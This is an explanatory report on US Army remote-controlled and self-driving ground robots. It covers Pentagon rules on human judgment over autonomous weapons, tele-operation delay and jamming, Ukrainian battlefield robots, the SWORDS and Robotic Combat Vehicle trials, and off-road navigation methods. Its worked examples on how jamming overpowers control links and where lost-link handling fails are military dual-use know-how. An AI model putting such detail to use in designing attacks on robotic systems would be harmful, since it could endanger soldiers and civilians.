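# Remote-controlled and autonomous military robots: the US Army's rules on human control and its push for self-driving vehicles

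## Who drives and who fires: the two questions behind military robots

An uncrewed ground vehicle is a land vehicle with nobody aboard. Armies use them to find and disarm bombs, scout, haul supplies, bring back the wounded and, more rarely, carry weapons. They range in size from machines one soldier can lift to vehicles as big as a truck. Either a person somewhere else or a computer on board drives them.

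Most military robots are tele-operated. A person at a distance sees through the robot's cameras and other sensors and directly controls its every movement by radio or cable. The operator steers much as a driver would, but has a narrower view and cannot feel the ground.

A self-driving vehicle finds and follows its own route. Its software builds a model of the surroundings from sensor data and uses that model to work out the next movement. A person may still choose the destination, watch the vehicle's progress and take over when it gets stuck. Many machines combine remote control and self-driving. The operator marks points on a map, the vehicle drives itself between them, and the operator steers by hand where the software fails.

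Newspapers, companies and officials use the word "autonomous" for both a driverless supply truck and a missile that picks its own target. The truck's software steers, while the missile's software decides to fire, which here means choosing the target. In a vehicle, a computer can do either job while a person does the other. Software can also search for targets, follow them and steady the gun while a soldier still chooses which one to fire at.

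The war in Ukraine has produced an aerial example of each mixture. According to the magazine Outlook India, Ukraine's defence ministry reported in June 2026 that it had interceptor drones for which an operator selects the target and orders the attack, and software then flies the drone to the incoming aircraft. A Russian drone strike on a filling station in Zaporizhzhia, which killed three civilians on July 6, 2026, seems to have reversed these roles. Operators directed the drone to the station, and onboard software then apparently picked out the object to hit, probably a set of propane tanks. That account comes from a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and recovered wreckage, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

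American policy on autonomous weapons covers the decision to fire but not the driving. The governing document, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the targets and does not apply to unarmed platforms. It therefore excludes an unarmed driverless truck but covers a gun that picks its own targets, even if a soldier drives the vehicle carrying it.

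The table sorts the Army's armed uncrewed ground vehicles by both questions.

| | A person decides to fire | Software decides to fire |
|---|---|---|
| **A person drives** | Robotic Combat Vehicle: the Army test-fired stand-ins for it, then cancelled it | None publicly known |
| **Software drives** | None fielded | None publicly known |

The Army began the Robotic Combat Vehicle programme in 2019 to build armed robots that soldiers would control from a crewed vehicle. A photograph in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) shows one of the programme's stand-in vehicles at a live-fire exercise in 2021. The programme did not survive, and Shephard Media's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options* lists it among the Army's failed or altered attempts at larger robotic vehicles. The Army has built prototypes of this class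 of vehicle but has not fielded a fleet, even with the most cautious arrangement, in which a person both drives and fires.

The best American examples of the mixed arrangements come from other services, and Horowitz (2025) describes two in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Navy has used the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships, since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly, but when more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can follow, the sailor can switch on an automatic mode in which the gun engages them by itself. A human crew steers the ship throughout. By contrast, in the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, drones meant to accompany a crewed fighter, software does much of the flying and a human pilot oversees the use of force.

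The rules allow the Army to copy the Phalanx arrangement on land. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from the extra approval by top officials that other autonomous weapons need. To qualify, a weapon must have an operator supervising it, target objects rather than people, and defend a base or crewed vehicle from attack. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend remote-controlled or self-driving vehicles in the field. On paper, the Army could therefore use ordinary procedures to field a robot with a soldier at the controls and a gun that fires automatically at incoming drones.

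For the bottom right of the table, where software both drives and fires, the evidence supports only "none publicly known." The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing by the body that does research for members of Congress, reports that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons and that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is developing any. Engineering difficulty is another reason to expect the cell to be empty. Horowitz, whose office at the Pentagon rewrote the directive, thinks an autonomous tank is probably one of the hardest weapons to build and test, because it could meet so many different situations and targets on the ground. He expects such a tank to have close human oversight and a narrow set of missions unless AI improves a great deal. He also thinks that ships and aircraft are easier for software to target than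 individual people are, and that the open sea and sky are less cluttered than a battlefield on land.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Most public discussion of armed robots uses a different vocabulary. If a human is "in the loop", a person must approve each engagement. If a human is "on the loop", the weapon engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If humans are "out of the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets with no further human action. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) notes that technology companies and legal scholars both use these terms.

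Phrases such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" are common shorthand, not the Pentagon's legal categories. The Congressional Research Service matches them to the directive's classes of weapon, but the fit is loose. Under that scheme, a "fire and forget" missile, which homes in on a target that a person has selected, is an "in the loop" weapon, although the person may have no further control over it after launch. A weapon with a human "on the loop" still counts as autonomous under the directive, because it can select and engage targets without waiting for human approval.

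Horowitz writes that his office deliberately left the phrase "human in the loop" out of the directive's 2023 text. The directive instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise that judgment before the weapon leaves its base. He objects that "in the loop" suggests continuous supervision at the moment of firing, which even today's guided missiles do not get. He has an interest in the matter, since he is defending his own office's work and wants the armed forces to adopt autonomy faster. DiNapoli instead argues for "meaningful human control", a phrase that, by Horowitz's account, the US government has consistently opposed. They differ over timing. Whether "in the loop" is misleading or worth keeping depends on whether an informed decision before launch is enough or a person ought to judge the particular target at the time of the attack.

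Senior officers have mistaken the shorthand "human in the loop" for the rule. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says he was "simply wrong". Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review promised a human "in the loop" for decisions on their use.

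The "loop" can also refer to driving. At Fort Benning, Georgia, the Army is testing self-driving cars and vans, each with a safety driver ready to take the wheel. The safety driver is a human on the loop in the ordinary sense of the phrase, even though the vehicle is unarmed.

### Why the Army wants robots, and who is involved

The Army's most obvious reason for using robots is to keep soldiers away from danger. In November 2026 it tested robots from six companies in Hawaii to see whether they could carry supplies forward and casualties back. A colonel in the Army's Pacific command said in MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements* that the aim was to move further and faster "with less risk to our soldiers". He added that moving one wounded soldier on foot in tropical heat can take four others, so each casualty may remove five people from the fight. Evaluators found that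 some of the robots lacked mobility and some carried their load too high to stay stable.

Other work is dull rather than dangerous. Soldiers often leave training to drive troops or fetch supplies around their own bases, and the Army's technology officials want software to take over those trips, according to El Cronista's *Robotaxis could be coming to US Army bases*. Peck (2026) reported in *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* that the Army also plans cold-weather trials at Camp Ripley, Minnesota.

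These reasons all support a vehicle without a driver, but none of them supports a weapon that chooses its own targets. An enemy can jam the radio link that tele-operation depends on, so the main military argument for such a weapon is that it could operate without reliable communications. The Congressional Research Service gives this as the main benefit people expect from lethal autonomous weapons, and Horowitz makes the same argument about a possible war in the Pacific.

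Several institutions share the decisions. Congress pays for the robots and sets conditions in the annual defense authorization act. It has ordered the Secretary of Defense to notify its defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The Pentagon issues the directive, and its top officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The Army decides which vehicles it needs, tests them with soldiers and buys them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, or DARPA, funds research that is years away from use. The Defense Innovation Unit is a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for military use. In May 2026, it and the Army launched the contest behind the Fort Benning trials. The contest is worth up to $30 million.

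The Pentagon also plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command to advance robotic and autonomous capabilities across the services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). In a memo published on December 3, 2026, the Pentagon set milestones for establishing the command by October 2027, but support in Congress was uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

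"The Pentagon" is the everyday name for the Department of Defense. Officials have used "Department of War" as a secondary official title since an executive order of September 2025 (Military Times, *Senate committee backs Department of War name change*, 2026). In July 2026, the House of Representatives voted 216 to 212 for a defense bill that would write the new name into law (Freking, *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*, 2026). In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate the final bill.

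### Two lines of development

Remote control and self-driving have separate histories. The Soviet Union sent radio-controlled tanks with machine guns into Finland in 1939, each controlled by a crew in another tank, and from 1942 the German army steered small tracked demolition charges by cable. American forces used remote-controlled robots in Iraq, mainly against roadside bombs, and had about 150 there in 2004 and about 5,000 a year later. Self-driving began in the laboratory. In the 1960s DARPA funded a wheeled research robot that could find its way among wooden blocks, and around 1985 it funded a vehicle that drove itself on and off roads. In 2004 and 2005 it held races for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert.

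The Army kept its armed robots under remote control, with a soldier aiming the weapons, while it paid for vehicles meant to need no driver. Congress also pushed for uncrewed combat vehicles, setting a goal for them in the defense act for fiscal 2001. The distinction between driving and firing partly resolves the apparent inconsistency, since an unarmed truck that steers itself does not take any decision about force away from a person.

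Self-driving can still make human control of weapons harder, because the Army has also wanted robots that carry guns. A soldier who steers a robot through a village by camera watches the village the whole way, while one who steps in only to approve a shot may be seeing the place for the first time and may be watching several other vehicles too. Jamming makes the problem worse. When the link fails, a self-driving vehicle can continue along its route, but a gun that needs a soldier's approval cannot fire. The Army must either accept that or let software choose the target.

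## How a tele-operated robot works and where it fails

The operator of a tele-operated robot drives from pictures that are always slightly out of date. A camera on the vehicle takes a picture, an onboard computer compresses it, and a radio sends it to the control station, where another computer decompresses and displays it. The operator looks, decides, and moves a joystick or steering wheel. The station converts that movement into a few numbers, such as a steering angle and a throttle setting, and radios them to the vehicle, whose computer passes them to the motors. The next picture shows how the vehicle moved.

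Each step in driving a vehicle remotely adds delay. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026), volunteers drove a car-sized electric vehicle from a control station. The vehicle's cameras took a new picture every 67 milliseconds, and the video transmitter added up to 25 milliseconds more. The team did not measure the total delay. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) describes an experiment with a one-tenth-scale vehicle on a real wireless network. Signals took about 100 milliseconds to travel from the operator to the vehicle and about 300 to come back, for a total of about 400 milliseconds, not including the operator's reaction time.

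### The distance covered blind

During the delay the vehicle keeps moving. The distance it covers before any command based on the latest picture can take effect is

distance = speed × total delay.

The Army's draft requirements for the light version of the Robotic Combat Vehicle, as Defense Daily reported them, called for a speed of up to 25 miles per hour, or 11.2 metres per second. If the total delay were half a second, a figure used here only for illustration, the vehicle would travel 11.2 × 0.5 = 5.6 metres in that time, more than the length of most cars.

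| Speed | 0.2 s delay | 0.5 s delay | 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow walk (0.9 m/s) | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | 0.9 m |
| 6 mph (2.7 m/s) | 0.5 m | 1.3 m | 2.7 m |
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 2.2 m | 5.6 m | 11.2 m |

Controlling a robot by satellite adds a delay of roughly half a second. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a paper that an Army lieutenant colonel wrote at the Naval War College, puts the trip through a high-orbit satellite at a quarter of a second each way. In half a second, a robot moving through a tunnel at a slow walk would cover 18 inches, enough to run into a bomb just around a corner. A pilot in Nevada can fly a drone over Pakistan with the same delay because nothing appears suddenly in front of an aircraft at altitude. Shay concludes that the operator of a ground robot has to be close to it.

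The formula leaves out reaction time and braking, which also add to the stopping distance when the driver is in the vehicle. Suppose the driver takes one second to react and the brakes slow the vehicle by 4 metres per second every second, a modest rate for loose ground. From 25 miles per hour, the vehicle would stop in about 27 metres with the driver on board. A half-second delay from remote control would raise that to about 32 metres, making a simple emergency stop about a fifth longer.

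Delay also makes operators oversteer. The operator sees the vehicle drifting left and steers right, but the screen still shows the drift, so the operator steers further right and the vehicle swings too far. The easiest remedy is to slow down. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, asked ten volunteers to drive a simulated robot along a route as quickly and accurately as they could, while the joystick's commands were delayed by between zero and 500 milliseconds. As the delay grew, the drivers slowed down and still strayed further from the route. Both effects first became statistically significant between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Electrodes on the drivers' scalps picked up signs of extra mental effort at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds.

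Chen and colleagues suggest 400 milliseconds as the longest delay designers should allow, because they found no significant change between 400 and 500. But they tested ten people, so they could easily have missed a real difference. They also kept each delay constant, whereas the delay on a working radio network varies from moment to moment. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which variable delay on a mobile-phone network made remote driving worse.

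Software can recover some of the time lost to delay by estimating where the vehicle is now from data on where it was a moment ago. In *Physics-Informed LSTM-Based Delay Compensation Framework for Teleoperated UGVs* (2024), one operator took 148 seconds to finish a driving task without delay and 206 seconds with it. Prediction software cut the time to 182 seconds, recovering about two-fifths of the lost time. Because such software can only predict from what the sensors have already picked up, it cannot warn of a person who steps out from behind a wall during the delay.

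### Seeing through cameras

A flat picture makes distance hard to judge, and the operator cannot hear the engine strain. Kuczma and colleagues tested whether better displays help. Eighteen people, mostly students, each drove three laps of a course about 40 metres long in a car park. They had to park between cones, make a tight turn, weave around obstacles and stop at a line. On one lap they saw only camera pictures, and on another they saw only a view from above built by a laser scanner, which measures the distance to surrounding objects. On the third they had both.

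With cameras alone, drivers stopped an average of 45 centimetres from the line, against 27 centimetres with the combined display, which they also rated the easiest to use. The team concluded that the combined display "maximizes safety margins", but the collision counts do not support this. Drivers hit between 1.5 and 1.9 obstacles per lap with every display, and slightly more with the combined display than with cameras alone, though the differences were not significant. The drivers were inexperienced, but these collisions happened in good light, over a short radio link and with no enemy present.

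Soldiers reported a similar problem on rough ground. *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises* (Lacdan, 2020) describes an experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the summer of 2020, in which soldiers drove armoured vehicles by remote control. One sergeant complained that he could not see downward as the vehicle came to a steep slope, which made it easier to roll over. An Army engineering director said the sensors could not tell a shallow puddle from a hole eight feet deep. The general in charge, Ross Coffman, said the robots still needed the sensitivity of a driver who changes to a lower gear by instinct in soft sand.

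More cameras give operators a wider view but also more to watch. Another sergeant at Fort Carson said that the two-person crew could handle the extra work, but that the frenetic pace of operating with all-round cameras made the robots hard to run. DefenseScoop's *'The simpler, the better'* reports that the Army was learning from soldiers that simpler robot controllers are better. Fatigue is harder to judge from the driving studies, because a lap in the car park took about two and a half minutes and a participant's whole session about 45, while a reconnaissance mission can last many hours.

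### Bandwidth and line of sight

Video takes up most of the radio link. The three cameras on the vehicle in the car park each produced 15 pictures a second, at 960 by 600 pixels. Without compression, at the usual 24 bits per pixel, the video would need about 620 megabits per second. Compression reduces that greatly, but heavier compression removes detail and can add delay. Steering commands need very little capacity, so an operator can have enough signal to send them but not enough to see their effect.

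Robots working near one another also compete for the same frequencies. In spring 2021, Army engineers mounted radios on Humvees at a base in New Jersey and drove them through open, wooded and built-up ground (Douglas, 2021, *Army engineers field-test robotic combat vehicle communications*). One aim was to work out how much bandwidth the Army could give each small group of vehicles before combining the groups into platoons. The engineers wanted to know this before a larger experiment with soldiers.

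Hills, walls and trees weaken the signals. Shay wrote that concrete, stone and steel absorbed so much of the signal from the robots of her time that in a city the operator had to stay within a few dozen yards. In a briefing covered by the military communications association AFCEA, Coffman said an operator could control a robot from more than a kilometre away on flat ground, and that dense forest was the hardest place to extend that range. He called distance "a physics problem" that America's adversaries share. The Army planned to put a relay radio on a drone tethered to the ground, high enough to send signals over some of the obstacles.

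### Jamming and the lost link

A jammer transmits noise on the robot's frequencies until the receiver can no longer pick out the real signal. A jammer near the robot has an advantage because, in open ground, radio power falls roughly with the square of distance. If the operator is 2,000 metres from the robot and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres beyond it, the jammer's signal is 16 times stronger than the operator's when it reaches the robot. The operator's video receiver is 2,500 metres from the jammer, and the robot's signal is still stronger than the jammer's there. With simple radios, the operator could therefore still see clear video from a robot that no longer receives commands.

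Engineers can reduce the effect of jamming with radios that change frequency and with directional antennas, which concentrate power towards friendly vehicles and pick up less from the jammer's direction. The Army tried directional antennas against simulated jamming in the New Jersey test. It had also attacked its own radios electronically at Fort Carson in 2020, and Coffman said they corrected themselves by switching bands, according to Defense News' *Heavy robotic combat vehicles put to test in the Colorado mountains* (2020). Both accounts rely on officials' descriptions and give no figures for how often or for how long the robots lost their links.

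Designers must decide in advance what the robot does when commands stop arriving. A robot that kept following its last command could drive into a ditch or a crowd. The simplest safeguard is a timer that stops the vehicle if it receives no valid command within a set period. Stopping needs no navigation, and it suits a robot beside a suspected bomb. In battle, a stopped robot is a stationary target and may block a road, and a soldier may have to walk out and fetch it.

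The robot can instead go back the way it came until it regains the signal. To do that, it must have recorded its route and know its current position. An enemy jamming its control link may also be jamming satellite navigation. The robot can estimate its position without satellites by counting wheel turns, but the errors build up, especially where the wheels slip. The route may also no longer be clear, and an enemy who follows the robot may find its operators.

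If a vehicle loses its link, continuing along a set route can take it out of the jammed area and let it finish its job. This also requires the most from the software, which must detect and avoid obstacles with nobody watching. The Army's draft requirements for the light Robotic Combat Vehicle included remote control, driving between marked points and following another vehicle. Defense Daily describes these as ways to control the vehicle, not as responses to a lost link, but a robot would need to be able to drive between points to continue alone.

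### Remote control in Ukraine

Ukraine has used large numbers of ground robots under wartime jamming. They carry supplies, bring back the wounded and sometimes fight. Ukraine's military software recorded 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026 and 19,940 in July, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine uses new unspooling ground drones for dangerous frontline wire work*. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 in August. These totals count missions whether or not they succeeded, so they do not show what share of robots lost their link or never came back. But Ukraine would have had little reason to more than triple its monthly missions between January and August if jamming routinely stopped the robots.

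*Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) reports a Ukrainian army claim that one remote-controlled robot with a machine gun held a frontline position for 45 days in late 2025. The robot was the only Ukrainian presence there, but it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. Kirichenko also writes that ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones.

Aerial drones can avoid jamming more completely when they are guided by fibre-optic cable. Russia began using such drones on a large scale in August 2024, and Ukraine copied them. The drone unwinds a cable thinner than fishing line that carries commands to it and clear video back to the operator, so there is no radio link to jam. Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* gives a range of more than 30 kilometres, and about 40 for one Ukrainian model. Vivdych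 (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that by September 2026 fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about 20 percent.

These figures are for aircraft and may not carry over to ground robots. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break even in flight. A ground vehicle would have to lay it past stumps, wreckage and its own wheels, and other vehicles could drive over it. The Ukrainian company Ratel Robotics has a ground robot that carries up to four cable-guided drones towards the front and launches them there, while the operators of both stay further back, according to Adevărul's *Ucraina testează roboți tereștri capabili să lanseze drone pe fibră optică*, a Romanian report. The cable protects only the drone's connection to the robot, so if the robot is controlled by radio, a jammer can still cut the operators off from the drones.

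A robot can also be lost while its control link still works. In an attack reported on November 6, 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots at Russian lines without soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). In another operation, code-named Vivaldi, Ukraine used robots to break into enemy lines and disrupt the defences before infantry followed (The Cipher Brief, 2026, *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield*).

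### Bomb-disposal robots and SWORDS

American bomb-disposal robots did well partly because bomb disposal exposes few of the weaknesses of remote control. According to Shay, the US military had sent at least 6,000 ground robots to Iraq and Afghanistan by about 2010. Two popular models, the PackBot and the Talon, weighed between 50 and 100 pounds and reached about six miles per hour. One soldier controlled each robot from nearby and used it to look under vehicles and inside buildings, tunnels and caves. The operator could drive the robot forward slowly, stop and look again, and if the bomb went off, the Army lost only the robot.

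The Army then armed a modified Talon with an M249 light machine gun and called it SWORDS (Special Weapons Observation Remote Direct-Action System). The robot was about three feet tall and had a top speed of five miles per hour, according to Gilmore (2006), in *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'*. A soldier aimed and fired the gun through a terminal. The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, promised great accuracy because the gun sat on a stable mount and fired electronically. One of its executives claimed that a soldier who could hit a basketball at 300 metres could hit a coin with SWORDS, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. The Army also tested the robot's resistance to jammers.

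The Army first declared SWORDS ready in 2004 but held it back over safety. Lemonodor's blog post *SWORDS* (2007) reports that the robots tended to spin out of control and that weak signals delayed their orders until engineers modified them. Three went to Iraq in June 2007. *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007) reports that the Army had approved 80 more under an urgent order, but that a spokesman blamed limited funding for the delay in sending them.

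There is no record that the three robots ever fired in combat. Duane Gotvald, an Army robotics official, said in a statement quoted by Shay that the 3rd Infantry Division had used them for surveillance and guard duty but had not yet used the gun in combat. Shay writes that the test ended without a shot and that the Army never publicly explained exactly why.

The robots also hardly moved, because senior officers were uneasy about sending them on combat missions and had them placed in fixed positions, according to National Defense, a defence-industry magazine. Robert Quinn, who ran the Talon business at Foster-Miller, asked the magazine "why not just put it on a tripod". He said the Army had not worked out tactics for armed ground robots and could not do so until it had enough of them to train with. *Gun-toting robots* adds that the robots stood behind sandbags, partly because of "involuntary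 movements".

Those movements led to a story that SWORDS had turned on American soldiers. In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for ground vehicles, told a robotics conference that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) reported this as robots apparently trying to aim at the soldiers beside them. Fahey did not say when or where the movement happened, and his quoted words do not mention a robot aiming at anyone.

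Foster-Miller disputed the story. Its spokeswoman said there had been only three uncommanded movements, which Gizmodo's *Combat robots not being withdrawn from Iraq* attributes to a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a burnt-out motor that let a robot slide backwards down a hill. The company had a product to protect, and its list does not show whether Fahey was describing one of these cases. Both accounts agree that a robot moved without an order, but neither gives evidence that it chose a target.

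The faults still matter for human control, because a bad wire could move SWORDS even though a person held the controls throughout. A sudden movement that would be a nuisance in a bomb-disposal robot endangers everyone nearby when the robot carries a loaded machine gun.

### The soldier experiments of 2020 and 2022

The Army's next attempt used much larger vehicles. For the Robotic Combat Vehicle experiments, it converted old M113 armoured personnel carriers into stand-ins for robots it had not yet built. Soldiers controlled them from modified Bradley fighting vehicles fitted with touchscreens and all-round cameras. Under the plan in U.S. Army's *Soldiers to operate armed robotic vehicles from upgraded Bradleys*, each control vehicle had a driver and a gunner in front and four soldiers in the back, who operated two robots. That made two operators per robot, or three soldiers per robot counting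 the driver and gunner.

In a month-long trial at Fort Carson in 2020, soldiers used two control vehicles to operate four robots armed with 7.62-millimetre machine guns, mostly as scouts. They could control the robots from up to 2,000 metres away in good conditions, but struggled to reach that distance in dense forest. Defense News reported that the robots typically drove up to about 1,000 metres ahead of the control vehicle. A small group of infantry at Fort Benning also spent a month that year with four lighter stand-in robots, according to the U.S. Army's *'Game Changer' for RCVs at Fort Benning*.

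Coffman called the Fort Carson experiment "100 percent successful" because its purpose was to learn, but he saw problems with the equipment. The robots' ability to find enemy positions impressed him, though the soldiers had trouble getting precise detail at a distance. The target-recognition software worked while a robot stood still, but getting it to work on the move and pass what it found to a gunner remained a problem. The guns and sensors also needed better stabilisation, which Coffman attributed partly to the age of the converted carriers.

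Soldiers learned the controls quickly. Coffman said operators needed about 30 minutes of training, rather than the days he had expected. At an earlier demonstration in Washington state, soldiers said they felt comfortable after two days. Both figures probably measure how soon a soldier can work the touchscreen, which is easier than driving across unfamiliar ground under fire with a poor picture.

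The next experiment, at Fort Hood, Texas, in the summer of 2022, was three times as large, with six control vehicles and 12 robots in four platoons. This time the Army used prototypes of the light and medium vehicles, and the soldiers practised reconnaissance against other soldiers playing a well-equipped enemy. Aliotta (2022), in *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making*, reported that the soldiers using the robots were starting to feel comfortable sending them into risky places first. He wrote as the trial was ending, and the officials he quoted worked on the programme, so his article is better evidence of what the Army tried than of how well the robots performed.

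According to Aliotta, the Army learned from 2020 that robots could extend a unit's reach once three technologies matured: a dependable control link, stabilised sensors and weapons, and autonomous movement. It also learned that two soldiers could handle one vehicle's driving, shooting and communications, but that it needed to lighten their mental load in long operations.

### The price in people and radio

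Remote control kept a person in charge of every shot in these trials, as the Army intended. "We don't want the machine deciding", Coffman said in 2020. Remote control also moved the crew out of the vehicle most likely to meet the enemy first. But the crew were only a kilometre or two away, in another armoured vehicle that an enemy could also attack. At Fort Carson, it also took 12 soldiers to run four robots. Shay had already objected that armed robots would not save manpower, since each needed an operator and someone to repair it.

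A unit that adds tele-operated robots needs more operators and more video links in the same stretch of spectrum. Giving one operator several robots would reduce the need for operators but not for video links, and it may fail when the operator is busiest. In an Army demonstration reviewed by Chen, Haas and colleagues (2006) in *Human-Robot Interface*, one soldier could manage several robots in calm conditions but only one during an attack. The Army hoped that better navigation software would change the ratio of operators to robots, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). A robot that steers itself between points can also work with fewer pictures and a slower link, because nobody has to correct its path several times a second. However, a soldier who must approve a shot still needs a clear, recent picture of the target.

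## How a vehicle drives itself off road

A self-driving vehicle makes its steering decisions on board, so radio delay does not affect them and a jammer cannot interrupt them. *AlphaTruck* (2026), which presents a one-fifth-scale test truck, explains that all the driving software has to run on the vehicle because GPS and radio are often unreliable off road. Several times a second, the software senses the surroundings, works out where the vehicle is, judges which ground is passable, chooses a path, and moves the steering, throttle and brakes.

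Roads make most of these steps easier. DARPA's call for research proposals, *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020), explained why self-driving cars had advanced faster than military vehicles. A car has detailed maps, an accurate position and a short list of things to recognise, such as other vehicles, traffic signals and pedestrians. Open country is poorly mapped, with no lanes or driving rules, and it has soft soil, plants that bend and hundreds of kinds of obstacle. Earlier military systems had averaged no more than 2.5 metres per second there, or about 6 miles per hour.

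### Sensing and locating

Most self-driving off-road vehicles combine cameras with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance by timing the reflections of its pulses. Cameras pick up colour and texture but do badly in the dark. Lidar works at night, but a cloud of dust reflects its pulses and can look like a solid object. Radar works through dust but gives a coarser picture. DARPA's test vehicles carried all three, along with infrared cameras and sensors that measure the vehicle's own motion, according to the trade website Army Technology.

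A ditch is harder to detect than a rock because nothing sticks up. A scanner on the roof looks across the ditch at a shallow angle, and the near edge hides everything except the top of the far wall. The depth it can detect is roughly

visible depth = scanner height × ditch width / distance.

A scanner mounted 2 metres up can detect the top 40 centimetres of the far wall of a 1-metre-wide ditch from 5 metres away, but only the top 11 centimetres from 18 metres. With the same modest braking as in the earlier example, a vehicle travelling at 25 miles per hour needs almost 16 metres to stop, plus another 2 if its software takes a fifth of a second to react. The software therefore has to recognise the ditch while it still looks like a shallow dip.

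Vehicles usually find their position by GPS. An ordinary receiver can be several metres off, but a correction signal from a ground station can cut the error to centimetres. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) describes tests of a full-size military buggy whose corrected receiver reported its own accuracy as 3.6 centimetres.

Without GPS, the vehicle estimates how far it has moved from its motion sensors and from successive lidar scans. If a tree trunk is 20 metres ahead in one scan and 19 in the next, the vehicle has moved about a metre. The software compares thousands of such points. Even so, a hypothetical error of 1 percent of the distance travelled would put the vehicle 150 metres off after 15 kilometres.

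That error matters a great deal when the vehicle has to find a particular bridge, but hardly at all when it has to avoid a rock, because it measures the rock's position relative to itself. Digi24's *Pentagonul testează roboți de război care vânează ținte în grup, fără GPS*, a Romanian report, says that DARPA's newest vehicles build their own maps as they go, without satellite signals. Soldiers may still give such a vehicle its destination as a GPS location, as Army engineers did in the U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting*. If the satellite signal then fails, the vehicle still has the coordinates of its destination but must estimate its own position.

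### Judging the ground

The software next turns the sensor data into a map of the immediate surroundings. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the company Field AI, used a map 100 metres square, centred on the vehicle and divided into cells 40 centimetres across. The software gives each cell a maximum speed and a penalty that is higher where the ground looks rougher or riskier.

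*Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) divides methods of judging ground into three types. The first uses shape, such as slope and roughness. This works on bare ground but fails in tall grass, which a laser scanner cannot distinguish from a solid obstacle of the same height. The second uses appearance, labelling camera images as grass, rock or trail. A camera can recognise a puddle, but as Chip.pl's *Sześć kół, wojskowe rakiety i ani jednego kierowcy* (2026) points out, it cannot show how deep the mud is. The third uses vibration, wheel slip and suspension movement. These can be measured only once the vehicle is on the ground being judged, so developers use the measurements to teach the software what similar ground will be like.

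Developers can also teach the software by example. Triest and colleagues recorded about four hours of human driving across all four seasons. The training procedure adjusted the penalties assigned to terrain until the path with the lowest total penalty resembled the driver's route, so nobody had to label the terrain by hand.

The map always has gaps, because laser points thin out with distance and bushes hide whatever is behind them. Triest and colleagues trained their software to fill these gaps by predicting the whole map and comparing its prediction with the fuller map recorded after the vehicle had driven past. A version without this training assigned a low penalty to vegetation outside the camera's view, drove towards it and got stuck in a dead end.

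### Planning, steering and asking for help

To choose a path, the software simulates many possible combinations of steering and speed. It rejects any that break a cell's speed limit and scores the rest:

score = sum of the cell costs along the path + weight × distance left to the goal.

The vehicle takes the path with the lowest score. Suppose two paths end equally close to the goal. One crosses ten cells of grass, scored at 3 each, for a total of 30. The other follows 25 cells of trail, scored at 1 each, for a total of 25, so the vehicle takes the trail. If the software had scored grass at 2, the grass path would have totaled 20 and the vehicle would have taken it.

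A cautious planner also accounts for how bad a cell might turn out to be. Suppose a cell has a 90 percent chance of being grass, with a penalty of 1, and a 10 percent chance of hiding a rock, with a penalty of 20. Its average penalty is 2.9. The average over the worst fifth of outcomes is 10.5, so a planner that uses this figure will take a long detour to avoid the cell. Triest and colleagues made their software more cautious when the vehicle was moving fast and less cautious when it was making little progress.

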